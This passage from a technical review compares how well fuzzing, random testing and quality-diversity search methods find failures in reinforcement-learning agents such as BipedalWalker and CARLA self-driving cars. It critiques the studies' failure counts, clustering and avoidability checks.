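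The number of failures a method finds depends on the setup, even when repeated runs agree closely. In Kang and colleagues' main experiment, random testing found 8,026 failures in a BipedalWalker agent in 12 hours, and its count varied by less than 1% between repeats. In another 12-hour search for their retraining experiment, it found 4,399 before the retraining. MDPFuzz's lead over random testing was 49% in the main experiment and 104% in the second search. The top three methods kept their order, so the order is more dependable than the size of the gaps.

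Kang and colleagues report, as one measure of efficiency, that MDPFuzz needed about one change to a starting state per unique failure on MountainCar. Yet only 1.31% of its tests (about one in 76) revealed a failure. The measure apparently leaves out most of the changes that didn't lead to a failure, so testers can't use it to estimate how much testing it takes to find one.

### One mistake, many unique failures

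Kang and colleagues count two failures as different if either their starting conditions or their runs differ. They reason that a car may hit the same obstacle from two slightly different positions because of two flaws, such as misjudging the distance and reacting too slowly. But the rule also counts such crashes as two failures when the same flaw caused both.

In the version of BipedalWalker that Mazouni and Gotlieb describe, the terrain is a list of 15 obstacles, each one of four types. If the robot trips over the third obstacle and its laser scanner reaches no further than the fourth, the other 11 have no effect on the fall. Those 11 can be combined in 4¹¹ ways, so a single mistake could produce about 4.2 million unique failures.

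Kang and colleagues also measured variety by grouping similar failures into clusters, using a method from *The Pursuit of Diversity*. They grouped the failures once by how the run started and once by the behaviour during the run. The table gives the average number of clusters.

| Method | BipedalWalker: starts | BipedalWalker: behaviour | CARLA: starts | CARLA: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
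| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| Diffusion-based generation | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| Quality-diversity search | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most failures but the fewest kinds of behaviour. Its 291 failures averaged about 146 per cluster of similar behaviour, compared with 25 for random testing and 18 for diffusion-based generation. An engineer who wants to know the different ways the car can crash would learn more from the 157 failures found by random testing than from MDPFuzz's 291.

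The order is different on BipedalWalker, where diffusion-based generation found only 2.0 kinds of behaviour and random testing found 15.8. Varied starts don't guarantee varied failures. SeqDivFuzz's failures on BipedalWalker formed only 2.0 clusters of behaviour. Kang and colleagues credit it with the most varied behaviour there, but the figure they quote, 8.0, is for its starts.

Clusters of failures don't necessarily correspond to distinct defects. The clustering method chooses the number of clusters by a silhouette score, which measures how much closer each item is to its own cluster than to the nearest other one. This score requires at least two clusters, so a result of 2.0 may mean that the failures don't form separate groups at all. Kang and colleagues examined four BipedalWalker falls, two from each of two clusters. Those in one cluster were forward falls at low speed, and those in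 the other were backward falls. This is encouraging, but four falls are too few to show that clusters usually correspond to causes.

They also found that different methods had almost no failing starts in common, and concluded that the methods explore different regions. But two runs of the same method could also have almost none in common. With 15 obstacles of four types, there are about a billion possible terrains, so two separate sets of 444,764 random tests would share about 180, and the agent would fail on only about three of those. It would be better to compare whether the methods find the same clusters.

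Another of their experiments suggests that the failures may be more alike. They trained a classifier to predict a fall from 25 steps of a run. When trained on one method's failures, it was right at least 93% of the time on runs from every other method, compared with about 70% for always predicting "no fall". However, the failing examples were the last 25 steps before a fall, when the robot was probably already toppling, and that may look similar whatever the original mistake was.

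### Searching for variety directly

*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, by the same team as the MDPFuzz replication, examines whether quality-diversity search finds more varied failures. It compares MDPFuzz and random testing with two searches. MAP-Elites keeps the worst run of each kind, while Novelty Search ignores reward and looks only for new behaviour. Each method got 5,000 tests, and every experiment was repeated ten times.

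| Failures found, compared with random testing | BipedalWalker | LunarLander | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | +30% | +206% | +12% |
| Novelty Search | +56% | +152% | −23% |
| MDPFuzz | +17% | about equal | −27% |

MAP-Elites was the only method that found more failures than random testing on all three tasks. On LunarLander, it also covered 189% more kinds of failure than random testing, and Novelty Search covered 138% more. On the other two tasks, no method differed much from random testing in how many kinds of failure it covered.

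The researchers classified the LunarLander runs by position and speed at first touchdown. MAP-Elites used the same classification to guide its search, which favours it in the comparison. When the researchers compared how the failed runs ended, the failures found by the two diversity searches were up to 30% closer together than those found by random testing. The researchers suggest that the lander touched down in many different places, then slid and hit the same edge of the landscape. Many of these failures could therefore have the same cause.

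Results also depended on how the researchers defined behaviour. On BipedalWalker, they tried four definitions based on features such as distance travelled, body angle and motor force. Novelty Search found 90% more failures than random testing under the best definition and about 20% fewer under the worst. MAP-Elites varied less, finding between 11.5% and 30% more failures than random testing. It would therefore be the safer choice for a tester who doesn't know which features matter.

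### How quickly each method finds the first failure

Even one failure can be hard to find in a very reliable agent. Lin and colleagues compared how many tests each method needed to find its first failure, on agents that failed in 0.06% to 0.23% of random tests. The table shows averages over 20 repeats, with the time in brackets. Humanoid is a simulated walking robot whose starting pose and speeds are described by 47 numbers.

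| Method | CartPole | LunarLander | MountainCar | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 (1.9 s) | 70 (1.6 s) | 444 (2.2 s) | 525 (166 s) |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 (466 s) | 616 (93 s) | 96 (4.7 s) | 1,268 (400 s) |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 (68 s) | 614 (15 s) | 1,502 (8.4 s) | 1,117 (352 s) |
| Diffusion-based generation | 658 (25 s) | 836 (24 s) | over 96,000 (over 968 s) | 4,008 (1,310 s) |
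| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 (49 s) | 567 (13 s) | 656 (4.2 s) | 1,789 (572 s) |
| Random testing | 492 (15 s) | 533 (13 s) | 2,177 (10 s) | 1,261 (393 s) |

Prior Random Testing, which first tests the starting states that a person expects to be hardest, needed about an eighth as many tests as random testing to find failures on CartPole and LunarLander. In both tasks, many failures lay near the edges of the range of starting states, which the method tests first. On MountainCar, they lay somewhat to one side of the predicted spot, so the advantage was smaller.

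Random testing beat every other method on CartPole and LunarLander. All successful CartPole runs earn the same reward, so reward can't guide a search. In LunarLander, some successful landings in the middle of the range earn low rewards, which can draw a search away from the failures near the edge. But in MountainCar, low-reward successes surround the failures, which helps explain why MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests.

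That figure leaves out the 2,000 random tests that Lin and colleagues first gave MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, all of which the agent had passed. Including them raises MDPFuzz's total on MountainCar to about 2,100 tests, close to random testing's 2,177. At this agent's failure rate, a tester who ran 2,000 random tests would have a 67% chance of finding a failure and not needing the fuzzer.

Lin and colleagues also used two versions of MDPFuzz in this study. They kept its coverage model for three tasks but switched it off for Humanoid, where analysing each test took about 553 seconds. At that rate, preparing the 2,000 tests would have taken more than 12 days.

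The results from twenty repeats are quite uncertain because the number of tests before a first failure varies a lot. The Humanoid agent failed 112 times in 100,000 random tests, so random testing should need about 890 tests on average, not the 1,261 in the table. Compared with 890, Prior Random Testing needs about 41% fewer tests, not 58%. Its advantage over CureFuzz and quality-diversity search on Humanoid was not statistically significant.

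Finding the first failure quickly is a different goal from finding many failures or many kinds of failure. Quality-diversity search found many CartPole failures because it kept modifying starting states that had already led to failure, but it missed a group of failures near the left end of the track. Lin and colleagues say that running more tests would be unlikely to reveal them.

### Collisions that random testing didn't get credit for

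In the comparisons so far, the tester chooses only how a run begins. MORLOT, a tool from 2023, instead uses reinforcement learning to change the scene during the run, much like adaptive stress testing. It controls the car in front, a pedestrian and the weather to try to make a self-driving car break six requirements, such as avoiding collisions and staying in its lane. Its developers reported that it clearly beat random testing.

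In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the same driving system, TransFuser, in CARLA. They found that, under a default setting in the code, the program used CARLA's collision sensors to detect violations for MORLOT, but only the measured distances between objects for random testing. In random testing, a collision counted only if the distance reached zero, but in most real collisions the sensor registered contact while the measured distance was still slightly above zero.

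Giamattei and colleagues ran each method 20 times for four hours on three routes. The table shows the average number of violations per run.

| Method | Straight road | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLOT | 6.15 | 16.35 | 5.45 |
| Random testing, with collision sensors | 6.20 | 15.35 | 5.30 |
| Random testing, without collision sensors | 1.70 | 5.50 | 1.10 |

Without the sensors, random testing appeared to cause no collisions with the car in front. With them, it caused an average of 9.2 such collisions per run on the left-turn route, and MORLOT no longer had a statistically significant advantage on any route.

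MORLOT had little chance to learn. It stores what it learns in a table with one row for each exact combination of 19 measurements, such as positions and speeds. Almost every situation differed at least slightly from all earlier ones, so it could rarely reuse an earlier result. It also spent much of its time trying to make the car hit fixed objects such as traffic signs, but no such collision happened in these experiments.

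Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the tester's table with a neural network, which can treat similar situations alike, and trained it only to cause a collision with the car in front. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but significantly fewer on the left-turn route, where it learned to keep the two cars close together because this earned a steady reward without a crash.

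### Which rankings count avoidable failures

Of these comparisons, Kang and colleagues' is the only one that counted only failures that a reference agent avoided. MDPFuzz's lead on BipedalWalker is therefore a lead in avoidable failures, and it is the strongest evidence here that a guided search can find more of them per hour than random testing. The check may still favour some methods, because it also rejects solvable tests that are too hard for the reference agent.

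Lin and colleagues solved the starts they considered hardest. For CartPole, LunarLander and MountainCar, they also published separate agents to verify that every failure on those tasks was avoidable, so their rankings there should also reflect avoidable failures. For Humanoid, their only evidence is that they solved those hardest starts. Pang and colleagues relied on their rules for generating starts. The fault-diversity study likewise assumed that the BipedalWalker terrain was always passable because the obstacles were far enough apart. In its taxi game, a run fails only if the taxi hits a wall or takes an illegal action, such as dropping off a passenger who isn't there. An agent can always avoid both, so every failure was the agent's fault.

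Mazouni and Gotlieb did not add their own check for whether failures were avoidable when they repeated the MDPFuzz experiments. Their ranking is still correct if the avoidable share of failures is about the same for both versions. On the aircraft network, the simpler version found 175% more failures, so the ranking would reverse only if its avoidable share were less than 36% of the full version's. In CARLA, it found 33% more, so a share below 75% of the full version's would reverse the ranking. Shares may well differ by that much between tasks, since the confirmed share ranged from 38% to 89% in the Atari games described earlier. Nobody has measured how much they differ between search methods on the same task.

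The driving results of Giamattei and colleagues need the most caution, because the study did not check whether the collisions were avoidable and its improved tester controls the car in front. On the straight and right-turn routes, the tester learned to drive that car into roadside obstacles, leaving its tail in the tested car's lane. A car that hits an obstacle stops much more suddenly than one that brakes. If both cars are travelling at 36 km/h and the front car stops dead, the rear car needs about 7 metres to stop at a braking rate of 7 m/s², plus the distance it covers before reacting. If the front car only brakes equally hard, a gap equal to that reaction distance is enough. Some of the extra collisions may therefore have been unavoidable at the tested car's following distance, although a driver who had kept further back might have stopped in time.
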